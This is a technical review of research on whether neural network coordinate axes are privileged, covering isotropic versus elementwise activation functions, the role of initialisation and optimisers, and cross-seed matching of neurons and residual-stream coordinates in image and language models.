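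With 100 seeds per condition, the widest network gives 409,600 coordinates and a standard error of about 0.008 in excess kurtosis. The predicted −0.6 would be clear even in a single run, but the −0.02 for random feature directions would be barely detectable. At width 64 the standard error is about 0.03. A vector of 64 Gaussian coordinates has an average sample excess kurtosis of about −0.09, so the rotated copy is a better baseline than zero.

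Two further conditions would test whether the method works. Starting from weights large enough that training barely changes them should move the uniform result for single-coordinate features from −0.6 towards −1.2. If Adam behaves like sign descent here, replacing SGD with Adam should give a value near −2 from both small Gaussian and small uniform starts.

Deterministic starts need a different statistic because they have no random draw to average over. Suppose the hidden width equals the number of inputs, the target matrix $M$ is symmetric with no negative eigenvalues, and $U$ and $V$ both start at the same small multiple of the identity. Gradient flow then takes both to $M^{1/2}$. If both start at a small multiple of a rotation $Q$ instead, both end at $M^{1/2}Q$. The starting matrix alone determines the orientation, which is the same in every run. One could detect this by testing whether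 coordinates match between runs, as *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) does by gradually rotating one network's activations and measuring how the match declines. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) could also detect alignment, including alignment that leaves kurtosis near zero, because it compares how activations are distributed around the directions of different bases.

In the factored model, the proofs and the formula largely determine the result, so the test would mainly confirm the size of the effect. Testing a small transformer trained with SGD would be more informative, because nobody knows how much of its starting weights survives. The transformer should have a single normalisation scale per layer, and its token embeddings should start as Gaussian, uniform or rotated uniform draws of equal variance. With 10,000 tokens and 512 coordinates, the standard error of the excess kurtosis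 is about 0.002. The earlier formula for a partly surviving uniform start implies that the test could detect the start even if it contributed only 6% of the variance. The effect should be strongest in rare tokens, because training seldom updates their embeddings.

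## Experiments that change the activation function

Most hidden layers, unlike a transformer's residual stream, have an elementwise activation function, which acts on each coordinate separately. This function can make the coordinate axes special regardless of how the weights are initialised. The architecture fixes the function's axes, so they stay the same across runs even though each run draws new initial weights.

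George Bird, a researcher at the University of Manchester, has used small networks to test the effect of the axes along which an activation function acts. Bird first moved the axes, then removed them, and later built networks around functions that have no axes.

### Two versions of tanh

Tanh is an S-shaped function that squashes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Bird compares the usual elementwise version with an isotropic one:

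$$f_{\text{elem}}(x)=\sum_i\tanh(x_i)\,e_i,\qquad f_{\text{iso}}(x)=\tanh(\|x\|)\,\frac{x}{\|x\|}.$$

Here $e_i$ is the unit vector along axis $i$. The first function squashes each coordinate, while the second squashes the vector's length and keeps its direction.

For a vector on an axis, such as (2, 0), both functions give (0.96, 0). If we turn that vector by 30 degrees, it becomes (1.73, 1). The isotropic function then gives (0.83, 0.48), which still has length 0.96 and points at 30 degrees. The elementwise function gives (0.94, 0.76), which has length 1.21 and points at 39 degrees, closer to the diagonal. How far the elementwise function turns a vector depends on where the vector lies relative to the axes.

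The isotropic function commutes with every rotation, so $f_{\text{iso}}(Qx)=Qf_{\text{iso}}(x)$, while elementwise tanh commutes only with signed permutations. A hidden layer with the isotropic function therefore has full rotation symmetry despite being nonlinear:

$$W_2Q^\top f_{\text{iso}}(QW_1x)=W_2f_{\text{iso}}(W_1x).$$

If such a network starts from Gaussian weights and trains with SGD, the invariance proof applies, so every orientation of its hidden space is equally likely.

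However, replacing elementwise tanh with the isotropic version changes the strength of the nonlinearity as well as the symmetry. If a vector has 18 coordinates that all equal 0.5, elementwise tanh shortens it by about 8%, and the isotropic version by 54%. The two functions agree on the axes, but in a wide layer few vectors lie near an axis, and for the rest the isotropic function is usually much more strongly nonlinear.

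### Moving the preferred axes

For *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (May 2025), Bird designed a form of tanh that acts along any chosen set of directions. With 48 directions in a 24-dimensional space, arranged as 24 mutually perpendicular pairs of opposites, it is ordinary tanh in a rotated basis. Other numbers of directions give functions with no elementwise equivalent.

Bird trained autoencoders on MNIST and on CIFAR, a collection of small colour photographs. The main example had 24 hidden units and trained on MNIST for 100 epochs. Bird wanted the activation function to be the only source of preferred directions, so he drew the initial weights from independent Gaussians (the Xavier normal scheme) and used gradient descent with momentum, without normalisation or a weight penalty. Bird chose reconstruction over classification because a classifier's output has one coordinate per class, which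 would add other preferred directions.

The measure is the share of hidden vectors within about 26 degrees of a unit vector as it rotates through the plane containing two preferred directions. If the hidden vectors cluster around the preferred directions, the share peaks whenever the unit vector passes one. The share was low at every angle before training but had clear peaks at the preferred directions afterwards.

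In a control with 10 hidden units, Bird swept the spotlight through planes from the activation function's basis, the standard basis and a random basis. Only the activation function's basis gave a repeating signal. The standard basis gave one small peak, which Bird attributes to a chance overlap or a few stray vectors.

In this control, the program stores and updates the weights in the standard coordinates, while the activation function acts along rotated directions. In an ordinary network, the two sets of directions coincide. An axis-aligned initialisation or a coordinate-wise optimiser would favour the standard axes, so neither could explain clusters around the rotated ones. Elhage and colleagues' shared rotation did the reverse by rotating the coordinates of the initialisation and the optimiser together.

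With 25 evenly spread preferred directions in 24 dimensions, the hidden vectors clustered between the directions in the smaller autoencoders and on them in the larger ones. The activation function therefore determines which directions matter, but its symmetry alone does not determine where the clusters form relative to them.

### How an activation function affects the layer before it

In the smaller autoencoders, Bird measured the hidden vector before any activation function was applied, so squashing could not have produced the clusters directly. The function influenced these vectors through the gradient. Elementwise tanh multiplies each coordinate of the gradient by the slope of tanh at the matching coordinate of the hidden vector. At the vector (1.73, 1), a gradient of (1, 1) becomes (0.12, 0.42), and its angle from the first axis changes from 45 to 74 degrees.

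Isotropic tanh also alters the gradient, but in a way that doesn't depend on the axes. For any vector of length 2, it multiplies the part of the gradient along the vector by 0.07 and the perpendicular part by 0.48. If we rotate both the vector and the gradient, the result rotates with them.

*Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (July 2025) traces the effect of a single training step on one example. The step moves the hidden vector along this altered gradient by an amount that grows with the squared length of the layer's input. Bird suggests that the deflections caused by an elementwise function, repeated over many steps, gather hidden vectors in matching places around the axes. The calculation makes this plausible, but it doesn't predict where the clusters will form or how tight they will be.

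### Removing the preferred axes

The July study compares elementwise with isotropic functions in otherwise identical autoencoders. Each network reduces a CIFAR image from 3,072 numbers to a hidden vector, usually of 18, 24 or 32 coordinates, passes that vector through up to three more hidden layers of the same width, and reconstructs the image. Bird again used Xavier normal weights, zero initial biases, and momentum gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.08 and batches of 24. Training lasted 125 epochs, and a typical comparison used five networks for each activation function.

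To see how the hidden vectors were arranged, Bird projected them onto the plane of each pair of axes, kept those with more than 75% of their length in the plane, and overlaid all the planes in one density plot. Unlike the spotlight, this method preserves the vectors' lengths.

With elementwise tanh, the hidden vectors gathered into narrow beams along the axes or the diagonals between them, and the beams became denser in wider networks. With isotropic tanh, the vectors mostly formed smooth rings with no consistent orientation. The results on MNIST were similar.

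Rotation symmetry alone does not explain the smooth rings, because it also allows each isotropic network to form tight clusters in random directions. The rings are an experimental result about these networks and images. Some of the deeper isotropic networks did form clusters away from the axes, and Bird attributes these clusters to the task.

The two kinds of tanh also differ in how strongly they squash typical vectors, so Bird repeated the comparison with leaky ReLU, which divides negative values by 100 instead of setting them to zero. The elementwise version again produced beams, but the isotropic version did not. In the first hidden layer, the beams usually lay along a single diagonal, on which the coordinates have the same sign. A modified leaky ReLU that treats positive and negative values alike often produced beams along the axes, as tanh did.

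This pattern supports Bird's claim that a function's symmetry predicts the arrangement better than its exact shape does. Tanh and the modified leaky ReLU commute with reorderings and sign flips of the coordinates, whereas ordinary leaky ReLU commutes only with reorderings. The match is not perfect, because some networks with the modified function also had beams about 25 degrees from an axis.

### What the density plots can miss

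The evidence for beams and rings is mostly visual. Bird argues that existing statistics do not clearly distinguish narrow beams from broader clusters, and leaves a suitable numerical measure to future work. Reporting the excess kurtosis of each hidden vector, before and after a random rotation, would have usefully supplemented the visual evidence.

Bird reports that, late in training, the networks with 18 hidden units typically had about 2,000 projections above the 75% threshold with isotropic tanh and about 200,000 with elementwise tanh. The increase is large, but it doesn't establish Bird's conclusion that the great majority of hidden vectors had joined the beams. Each axis belongs to 17 of the planes, so a vector close to one axis is counted 17 times. As few as 12,000 images, less than a quarter of the training set, could therefore produce 200,000 projections.

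The threshold also hides some clusters completely. A vector with 18 coordinates of equal size has only a third of its length when projected onto any of the planes, so a dense cluster towards a corner of the cube would leave the plot empty. Bird interprets several nearly empty plots this way. A plot with few points can therefore mean that the vectors are either spread out or tightly clustered near a corner.

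### Faint spots on the axes

Some isotropic networks had faint concentrations along the axes, which should not happen systematically if the code is correct. Bird attributes them to the plotting method. Because the planes meet along the axes, the same few vectors appear there many times, so a small random excess or shortage of vectors looks larger near an axis than elsewhere. Similar spots appeared when Bird plotted 60,000 Gaussian vectors from 24 dimensions in random bases, although Gaussian vectors have no preferred directions.

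The start and the optimiser are unlikely explanations for the spots, because neither Gaussian weights nor momentum gradient descent favours the axes.

The data could create clusters, but in a network with this symmetry those clusters are equally likely to have any orientation. Bird found clusters caused by the data before training. Raw pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so all images share a large common component, which the first random matrix maps to one random direction of the hidden space. In the plots this produced spots that usually lay between the axes. Subtracting each pixel's average and dividing by its standard deviation removed most of these spots.

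### What the start decides in these networks

Bird reports that the beams' directions appear early and that later training mostly refines them, and infers that the directions depend strongly on initialisation. This fits the intermediate case, in which the axes are special but which one a feature occupies depends on chance. In several of the deeper tanh networks, however, the beams moved during training and merged on the axes.

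The dependence is on the particular random draw. Every network in both studies started from Gaussian weights, so the experiments cannot show whether a uniform or sparse distribution would change the result. They show that special axes can still appear with an isotropic initialisation and an equivariant optimiser when the activation function is elementwise.

The rotated tanh would be a good way to test the effect of the distribution of starting weights. Uniform starting weights would distinguish the standard axes, while the activation function would distinguish the rotated ones. Measuring alignment with each basis would then separate the two effects within a single network.

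Bird also speculates that isotropic networks may depend slightly less on the start, because momentum could carry the weights along the connected set of rotated solutions. In fact, momentum has no such effect. Let $Aw$ be the direction in which a small rotation of the hidden space moves the weights $w$, where $A^\top=-A$. The step is $v_{t+1}=\mu v_t-\eta g_t$, where $g_t$ is the gradient. Symmetry of the loss gives $g_t\cdot Aw_t=0$, and $v\cdot Av=0$ for any $v$, so

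$$v_{t+1}\cdot Aw_t=\mu\,v_t\cdot A(w_{t-1}+v_t)=\mu\,v_t\cdot Aw_{t-1}.$$

The step's component along the rotation is multiplied by $\mu$ at each update. Since momentum starts at zero, this component stays zero. The orientation therefore depends on the initial weights as much with momentum as with plain gradient descent.

### Networks without individual neurons

If no axis is special, the number of units in a layer is simply the dimension of its space, and a designer is free to choose the most convenient basis. Bird (2026), in *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies*, uses this freedom to resize networks. Any weight matrix can be written as $W_2=R\Lambda Q^\top$, where $R$ and $Q$ are orthogonal and $\Lambda$ is diagonal and holds the singular values. Leaving out the biases,

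$$W_3f_{\text{iso}}\big(R\Lambda Q^\top f_{\text{iso}}(W_1x)\big)=(W_3R)\,f_{\text{iso}}\big(\Lambda f_{\text{iso}}(Q^\top W_1x)\big).$$

The neighbouring matrices absorb $R$ and $Q$, and each unit of the middle layer now connects to only one unit of the next. Connections with small singular values contribute little, so one can remove them along with their units. One can also add units with singular values of zero without changing the output.

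Bird tested this on classifiers with two hidden layers of 100 units, trained on photographs from the Caltech256 dataset. Putting the middle layer into diagonal form, or adding up to 75 units, changed the outputs by less than 0.001%, which rounding could explain. Without retraining, removing 25 units changed the outputs by about 0.7%, removing 50 by about 4%, and removing 75 by about 63%.

Bird trained 40 classifiers of similar size on CIFAR-10 from different random orthogonal matrices and found that their singular values evolved almost identically. One would expect this if the random initialisation mainly determined the orientation of the hidden space, because rotating that space does not change the singular values. But all the singular values of an orthogonal matrix are 1, so the runs also began with identical spectra. Gaussian and uniform initialisations would provide a stronger test.

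If someone changes the basis partway through training, the optimiser's running averages have to change with it. Bird points out that momentum can be converted exactly but Adam's average of squared gradients can't, because the squares of the rotated gradients depend on products of different coordinates' gradients, which Adam doesn't store.

### Whether aligned neurons are desirable

Bird's position paper *Isotropic Deep Learning* (2025) argues that axis-aligned structure is an unintended bias. Designers rarely choose elementwise functions for their symmetry, yet these functions arrange the hidden vectors in a way the task may not need. Bird finds no compelling reason to expect this arrangement to be good in general, and proposes rebuilding activation functions, normalisation and other components around chosen symmetries. Bird wrote the paper for a conference track that invited bold positions,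 and its abstract presents the harms of the current functions as hypotheses to test.

One suggested harm is lost capacity. If every hidden vector lies along an axis, a layer of $n$ units has only $2n$ directions, and images that differ in many gradual ways may have to share one. The autoencoder results give some support for this. On standardised CIFAR images, isotropic tanh had a lower reconstruction error than elementwise tanh at every width and depth shown. Results on raw images were mixed, and in one comparison with 32 hidden units, elementwise tanh on raw images had the lowest error of all.

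These errors don't measure the harm from alignment alone, because the two functions also differ in how strongly they squash typical vectors. Keeping fine differences also helps a network with reconstruction, whereas a classifier can benefit from discarding them. Bird reports that isotropic tanh usually beats elementwise tanh in the deeper and wider classifiers on harder image datasets, but regards the function as a placeholder and leaves open how well isotropic functions perform in general.

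The main argument for aligned neurons is that researchers can interpret a network one unit at a time. *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* acknowledges that many interpretability tools depend on well-separated clusters. Isotropic networks could be harder to audit in medicine or the courts, and someone could choose them to hide how a system makes decisions. Bird recommends developing new interpretability tools alongside the new activation functions.

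Alignment helps with interpretation only if the aligned directions mean something. In *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, Bird picked out directions that seemed meaningful. One separated ships and aeroplanes from frogs, horses and deer, which Bird interprets as sky and water against woodland. Another responded to dogs, frogs and cats but also to cars, and Bird suggests that it detects eyes and also responds to headlights because they look similar. These labels are one person's interpretation of hand-picked examples, and other directions showed no such differences between categories.

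The main MNIST result also shows that a strong cluster can carry little information. In some planes, about 90% of the images lay within the spotlight at its peak. A direction shared by nearly all the images cannot by itself distinguish the ten digits, and it probably reflects something the images have in common, such as their dark background.

Much of the disagreement depends on whether a basis computed after training could replace the one that elementwise functions provide. Bird proposes computing one with independent component analysis, which separates a mixture into statistically independent signals. An isotropic network could then be rotated, without changing its outputs, so that each coordinate holds one of these signals. The method usually finds these signals by searching for directions in which the data are far from Gaussian. It might therefore work well on the isotropic networks that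 formed clusters, but it would find little in one whose hidden vectors form a smooth, nearly Gaussian cloud.

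## Measurements of trained networks

Bird could choose each network's activation function and starting weights. With networks that someone else has trained, a researcher can look for special axes by comparing runs that began from different random weights. The researcher first has to find the best way to pair the runs' coordinates. When the starting weights are independent draws from one distribution, which coordinate takes which role is random under both SGD and Adam, so coordinate 17 of one run has no particular relation to coordinate 17 of another, even if every axis has a clear meaning.

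### Matching by reordering and by rotation

Suppose we run the same inputs through two networks and record one layer's activations in matrices $X$ and $Y$, with a row for each input and a column for each unit. After centring the columns and scaling both matrices to the same overall size, we can define two distances:

$$d_{\text{perm}}=\min_{P}\|X-YP\|,\qquad d_{\text{rot}}=\min_{Q}\|X-YQ\|.$$

Here $P$ ranges over all reorderings of the units and $Q$ over all orthogonal matrices. Both distances are zero if the two runs learned the same axes in a different order, but only $d_{\text{rot}}$ is zero if they learned the same representation in unrelated orientations.

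Neither the best rotation nor the best reordering of units reduces the distance between two trained networks to zero. The best rotation always fits at least as well as the best reordering, because every reordering is also an orthogonal matrix. With 512 units, a rotation has 130,816 adjustable numbers, so it would fit better even if the axes mattered. A fairer test uses only reorderings and compares the fit before and after a random rotation of one network. If the axes are arbitrary, that rotation should make no difference on average.

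*Soft Matching Distance* extends matching by reordering to layers of different widths. Each unit in a layer of $N$ units has a weight of $1/N$, which can be split among several partners. Pairing each unit with its best partner would exaggerate how similar wide layers are to other layers. For example, two three-unit layers with nothing in common would both match a six-unit layer that contains copies of all their units. Soft matching gives each comparison a score of 50%.

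In a residual stream, one run's coordinate may also correspond to the negative of another's. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) proves that a transformer with RMSNorm and unequal normalisation scales computes the same function under any signed permutation of the stream. LayerNorm allows only reorderings and a flip of all the signs at once. To show why signs matter, Sweeney relabelled the coordinates of RMSNorm models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and tried to match them to the originals using activations. Matching by correlation recovered just under 50% of the pairs, while matching by absolute correlation recovered all of them.

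### Image networks: two baselines, two answers

Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, compared pairs of ResNet20 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starts. They reordered the neurons in one network to match those in the other as closely as possible. The agreement between matched neurons stayed nearly constant as they widened the networks up to 32-fold, and at all but the narrowest width it was lower than the agreement between two untrained networks.

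Earlier work had suggested that wide networks are close to being reorderings of one another. When researchers reordered one wide CIFAR-10 network's units to match another's and averaged the two sets of weights, the error rose by less than 2%. But Brown and colleagues found that averaging works better in wider networks even without reordering, and even when one of the two networks is random. They concluded that much of the improvement comes from wide networks' tolerance of noise, not from closer agreement between neurons.

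Their second experiment tested whether a network could work equally well in any basis. They took a small convolutional network with 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10, applied a random rotation to the first layer's values before the activation function, froze that layer and retrained the rest. They repeated this for each later layer in turn. They froze each layer because a trainable layer could learn to undo the rotation. Retraining did not restore the accuracy, and the error rose about as much as if the frozen layers had never been trained.

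Rotating a hidden vector before a ReLU can destroy information. In the two-unit example from the first section, a 45-degree rotation followed by a ReLU turned (0, 1) into (0, 0.71). It also turns (0.5, 0.5) into (0, 0.71), so no later layer can distinguish the two. A trained layer has learned which differences it can safely discard, but a random rotation makes the ReLU discard others.

Brown and colleagues found that a network depends on its own axes but that different runs do not learn the same ones. *Soft Matching Distance* reached a more positive conclusion about agreement between runs, based partly on the same architecture and dataset. For ResNet20 networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different seeds, the correlation between matched units was highest in the standard basis and fell steadily as one network's axes were rotated towards a random orientation. The same happened in early and late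 layers, between ResNet20 and another architecture, VGG16, and between networks trained on CIFAR-10 and networks trained on CIFAR-100, a version with 100 classes.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies used different baselines. Suppose, for illustration, that matched units correlate at 0.5 in untrained networks, 0.4 in trained ones, and 0.3 after one of the trained networks is rotated. Training would then have lowered the agreement, but the trained axes would still agree better than random directions. Untrained networks probably match well because many of their units respond to the same broad properties of an image, such as brightness, and such units correlate in any basis. Rotating a trained network preserves the geometry of its representation, so it is the better test of whether the axes matter. Brown and colleagues' result still rules out the stronger idea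 that each training run produces nearly the same neurons.

### Neurons that recur in language models

A transformer's feed-forward blocks apply an activation function to each unit, or neuron, separately, which distinguishes the neurons' axes from other directions. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, tested how often such neurons recur across five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random seed. They recorded every neuron's activation on 100 million tokens and found the highest correlation between each neuron in one model and any neuron in each of the others. They then subtracted the highest correlation that the neuron reached after an approximately random rotation of the other model's layers.

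They called a neuron universal if the difference averaged more than 0.5. Only 1,253 of GPT-2 medium's 98,304 neurons qualified, a little over 1%. The share was 1.26% in Pythia-160M, a model from another family, and 4.16% in GPT-2 small.

These percentages include only strong matches, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled threshold. A neuron that exceeds the rotated baseline by 0.3 is also evidence against arbitrary axes, but it is not included. Even if the percentages are low, the axes could be special in every run, because different runs could divide the same work among their neurons differently.

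Universal neurons usually had a clear interpretation. For example, one responded when the previous token contained a comma, and another responded to medical text. Universal neurons were inactive on most tokens and strongly active on a few, which gave their input values a high kurtosis. The input values of other neurons typically had a skew near 0 and a kurtosis near 3, as a Gaussian does. A random mixture of many features would also look Gaussian, so these statistics don't distinguish the other neurons from random directions.

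In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) followed five GPT-2 small models during training. The share of neurons that were universal rose from 4.74% after 100,000 steps to 5.71% after 300,000. Lowering the threshold for universality to 0.4 raised the final share to 11.33%, and raising the threshold to 0.6 cut it to 2.41%. More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next.

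They also report that switching off the universal neurons changed the model's predictions substantially, while switching off all the others, about 95% of the neurons, had little effect. The second result would be remarkable if true, and it deserves an independent check.

### A small preference in the residual stream

The residual stream has no activation function of its own, so there is less reason to expect its coordinates to match across networks. De Varda and colleagues tested this in 12 language models from six families. They recorded each model's response to 627 sentences and paired each coordinate of one model with the most strongly correlated coordinate of another. They then measured each pair's correlation on sentences they had not used for the pairing.

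Between Pythia-160M and the other models, the average correlation was 0.27 in the standard basis and 0.25 after a random rotation. The gap was small, at 0.021, but the correlation was higher in the standard basis in all 12 comparisons. Two Pythia-160M models with different seeds had a higher correlation, at 0.30, but the drop after rotation was similar.

Rotation also weakened the match with brain activity and with linguistic features. For two sets of brain scans from people reading the sentences, the correlation with the best-matched coordinate fell from 0.065 to 0.054 in one and from 0.071 to 0.052 in the other. For features such as grammatical correctness and emotional tone, it fell by between 0.018 and 0.054. In every comparison, a rotation chosen to maximise the match did better than the standard basis, usually much better. De Varda and colleagues therefore call the axes "partially canonical".

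The gap could partly reflect outlier coordinates instead of meaningful axes. In the standard basis, a coordinate with very large variance doesn't affect the others. A random rotation spreads that variance over all the axes, where it can dominate the other coordinates' contributions and lower each axis's correlation with any target. Rescaling all the coordinates to equal variance before the rotation would remove this effect.

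In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) goes further, concluding that the orientations of different runs are related by a uniformly random rotation. McCann fitted the best orthogonal matrix $R$ between the residual streams of nine Pythia-70M models, each with 512 coordinates. The distance $\|R-I\|$ averaged 31.99, compared with 32.00 for a random rotation, and the eigenvalues of $R$ were statistically indistinguishable from those of a random rotation.

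Neither result distinguishes arbitrary axes from axes that match perfectly but are in a different order. A random reordering of 512 coordinates leaves about one in place, so its distance from the identity is about $\sqrt{2\times511}$, or 31.97. Its eigenvalues also spread almost evenly around the unit circle.

McCann's third measurement, the distance from $R$ to the closest reordering, is more informative. It was 29.6, and would have been zero if the runs had differed only in the order of their coordinates. For an orthogonal matrix, this distance implies that the matched entries of $R$ average about 0.14, which McCann attributes to picking the best pairs from a random matrix. The runs clearly do not share one set of axes. But a preference as slight as the one de Varda and colleagues measured might be too small for this measurement to detect, especially if the search ignored coordinates that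 match with opposite signs.

Residual-stream coordinates probably agree less than neurons do, but the published numbers aren't directly comparable, because Gurnee and colleagues count strong matches while de Varda and colleagues average over all coordinates. If 1.26% of neurons beat the baseline by 0.5 and the rest only equalled it, the average advantage would be about 0.006, smaller than the gap in the residual stream. Applying one measure to both neurons and residual-stream coordinates in the same models would test this directly. De Varda and colleagues note that the standard basis comes much closer to the best possible match in image networks, whose layers have activation functions.

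Methods for merging models treat the residual stream and the feed-forward neurons differently. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) aligns independently trained transformers by applying one orthogonal matrix to the whole residual stream but only reordering the neurons within each feed-forward layer.

### Outlier coordinates change places

Outlier coordinates are the clearest case of special axes with arbitrary labels. In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) recorded which coordinates in their own 51-million-parameter model and in Pythia-410M had the largest values at the attention sink, the token that receives most of the attention.

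| Model | Seed | Three largest coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| 51M | 1337 | 207, 399, 308 |
| 51M | 2024 | 263, 114, 399 |
| Pythia-410M | Default | 357, 130, 966 |
| Pythia-410M | 1 | 110, 345, 27 |
| Pythia-410M | 2 | 424, 584, 216 |

The three Pythia runs have no coordinate in common. The two smaller models, which have 512 coordinates each, share coordinate 399. An overlap like this would happen by chance about once in 57 pairs, and chance is a reasonable explanation for a single overlap.

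In one training run of Pythia-410M, the three outlier coordinates that were largest at the end were already the three largest by about step 4,000 of 143,000. Their share of the sink token's squared length grew from 55% at step 16,000 to 99% at the end. The same coordinates were largest on ten unrelated passages of text.

McClendon and colleagues could not establish what determines which coordinates end up large. Adam's scaling of the updates sustains the group of large coordinates as a whole against weight decay, but it did not distinguish those that stayed large from those that later collapsed. The outcome might depend on the initial weights or on the order of the training data. Training several models from identical weights with different data orders would help to separate these explanations. If the same coordinates ended up large each time, the initial weights would have determined the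 outcome.

### Runs that share weights also share labels

Reordering neurons is a symmetry only if each run draws all its weights afresh. Brown and colleagues trained one network, copied its first few blocks into a second network, froze them and trained the remaining blocks from new random weights. Sharing two blocks was enough to significantly increase the agreement between the networks' neurons, both in an image network called ConvNeXt and in image transformers. In ConvNeXt, sharing blocks also made it easier to attach the later layers of one network to the early layers of the other without any reordering. The later layers started from independent random weights, so the shared blocks must have given their neurons a common order, probably through the residual connections.

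Sweeney found that models fine-tuned from the same base, which share all their starting weights, kept 96.2% to 100% of their coordinates in the same positions. Separately pretrained models, such as Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, had stable matches for only 0.5% to 3.1% of coordinates. A label such as "coordinate 17" can therefore be useful within a family of fine-tuned models but have no meaning outside it.

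Labels also persist, to a lesser extent, within a long training run. McCann compared one Pythia-70M model at steps 3,000 and 143,000 and found that the best rotation between the two was a distance of 16.81 from the identity. Its diagonal entries therefore averaged about 0.72, compared with close to zero between seeds. This suggests that much of the orientation was in place after 2% of training.

### Why a finished model does not reveal the cause

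Several causes could make axes recur across runs. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) attributes recurring neurons to the task. It proves that if two sufficiently small networks solve a sufficiently hard task, and their adjacent layers match up to linear maps, then their individual units must match too.

The activation function may explain this. If the activations fill the space, a linear match can hold both before and after a ReLU only if it reorders the units and rescales them by positive factors, so individual units must match up to scale. De Varda and colleagues point out that this explanation needs an elementwise activation function, so it doesn't predict special axes in the residual stream.

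They instead suggest an indirect route, in which a stream coordinate that receives most of its input from a few neurons may come to respond to the same things as those neurons. Adam's separate step sizes could favour such concentrated connections. The symmetry proof rules this route out as a systematic effect when the network is trained with SGD from a Gaussian initialisation and the stream has no other source of special axes.

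De Varda and colleagues measured the gap between the standard and rotated bases at 29 points during the training of Pythia models of five sizes, comparing two seeds each time. The gap averaged 0.003 before training, which was not statistically different from zero, and 0.014 at the end, with most of the growth after step 30,000. Any effect of the initial weights should fade during training, so this late growth is some evidence that the gap comes from the optimiser, the activation functions or the data rather than the initialisation.

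But agreement between seeds is a poor test of the starting distribution's shape, so a near-zero gap before training doesn't show that the start was isotropic. Two untrained embedding matrices with independent uniform entries would each have an excess kurtosis of −1.2 along their axes, but their coordinates would agree no better than those of two Gaussian matrices, because the draws are independent.

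The runs in a seed comparison normally draw different initial weights from the same distribution and use the same optimiser and activation function. These comparisons can show that trained axes are special, but identifying the cause requires experiments that vary the distribution, optimiser and activation function one at a time.

### Meaningful directions in an arbitrary basis

Even if the axes were arbitrary, the space could still have meaningful directions. A language model's output head stores a vector $u$ for each token and predicts the token whose vector has the largest dot product with the final stream vector. Rotating the stream and its weights together leaves these dot products unchanged, so each $u$ affects the prediction in the same way after any rotation.

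McCann's results suggest that different runs share some of their meaningful directions. McCann used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few learned features. An autoencoder trained on one Pythia run did worse on another run's middle and later layers than predicting the average activation. After a single fitted rotation, it explained 85% to 99% of the variance.

That recovery may show only that the rotation matched the overall shape of the two clouds of activations, not their features. In McCann's smaller test model, a similar autoencoder explained 94% to 98% of the variance of Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. The correlation of individual features' activity between Pythia runs is stronger evidence. It averaged at most 0.08 at any layer before the rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 after it, so the runs appear to share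 some features but not all.

*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) studies 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters and proposes that the predicted token's vector organises the space around it. For each prompt, Guda removes the part of the residual stream vector that lies along the predicted token's vector. Guda then finds the few directions in which the remainders vary most across prompts, and a second group of directions with less variation. On short questions, the first group had an effective dimension of about four in instruction-tuned models, regardless of the stream's width.

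To test what these directions do, Guda applied a fixed random rotation within one group at every step while the model wrote a continuation. Rotating the first group changed the first token for 64% of prompts, and 42.3% of the outputs became a different kind of response. When the second group was rotated, the first change came at token 5.6 on average, and 8.8% of the outputs became a different kind of response. Rotating a random group of 12 directions first changed the output at around token 23.

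These effects do not depend on the stored coordinates, and they may not depend on the predicted token. The first group has the most variation by construction, so rotating it generally moves the stream vector further than rotating a low-variation group. Guda also emphasises that the predicted token's vector lies 84 to 87 degrees from the main directions of variation. But in a stream with 4,096 coordinates, a random direction is typically within about a degree of perpendicular to any given axis, so a nearly right angle is not a sign of special structure.

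A measure of how tightly the cloud of activations is folded gives better evidence. Folding decreased from the first group of directions to the rest. On the most varied prompts, the decrease was 1.6 to 8.1 times as steep as when Guda ordered directions by variation alone. Guda acknowledges that the ordering by variation alone has no anchor, and suggests repeating the analysis with other tokens' vectors. If an unrelated token gave the same pattern, the structure would not be specific to the model's prediction.
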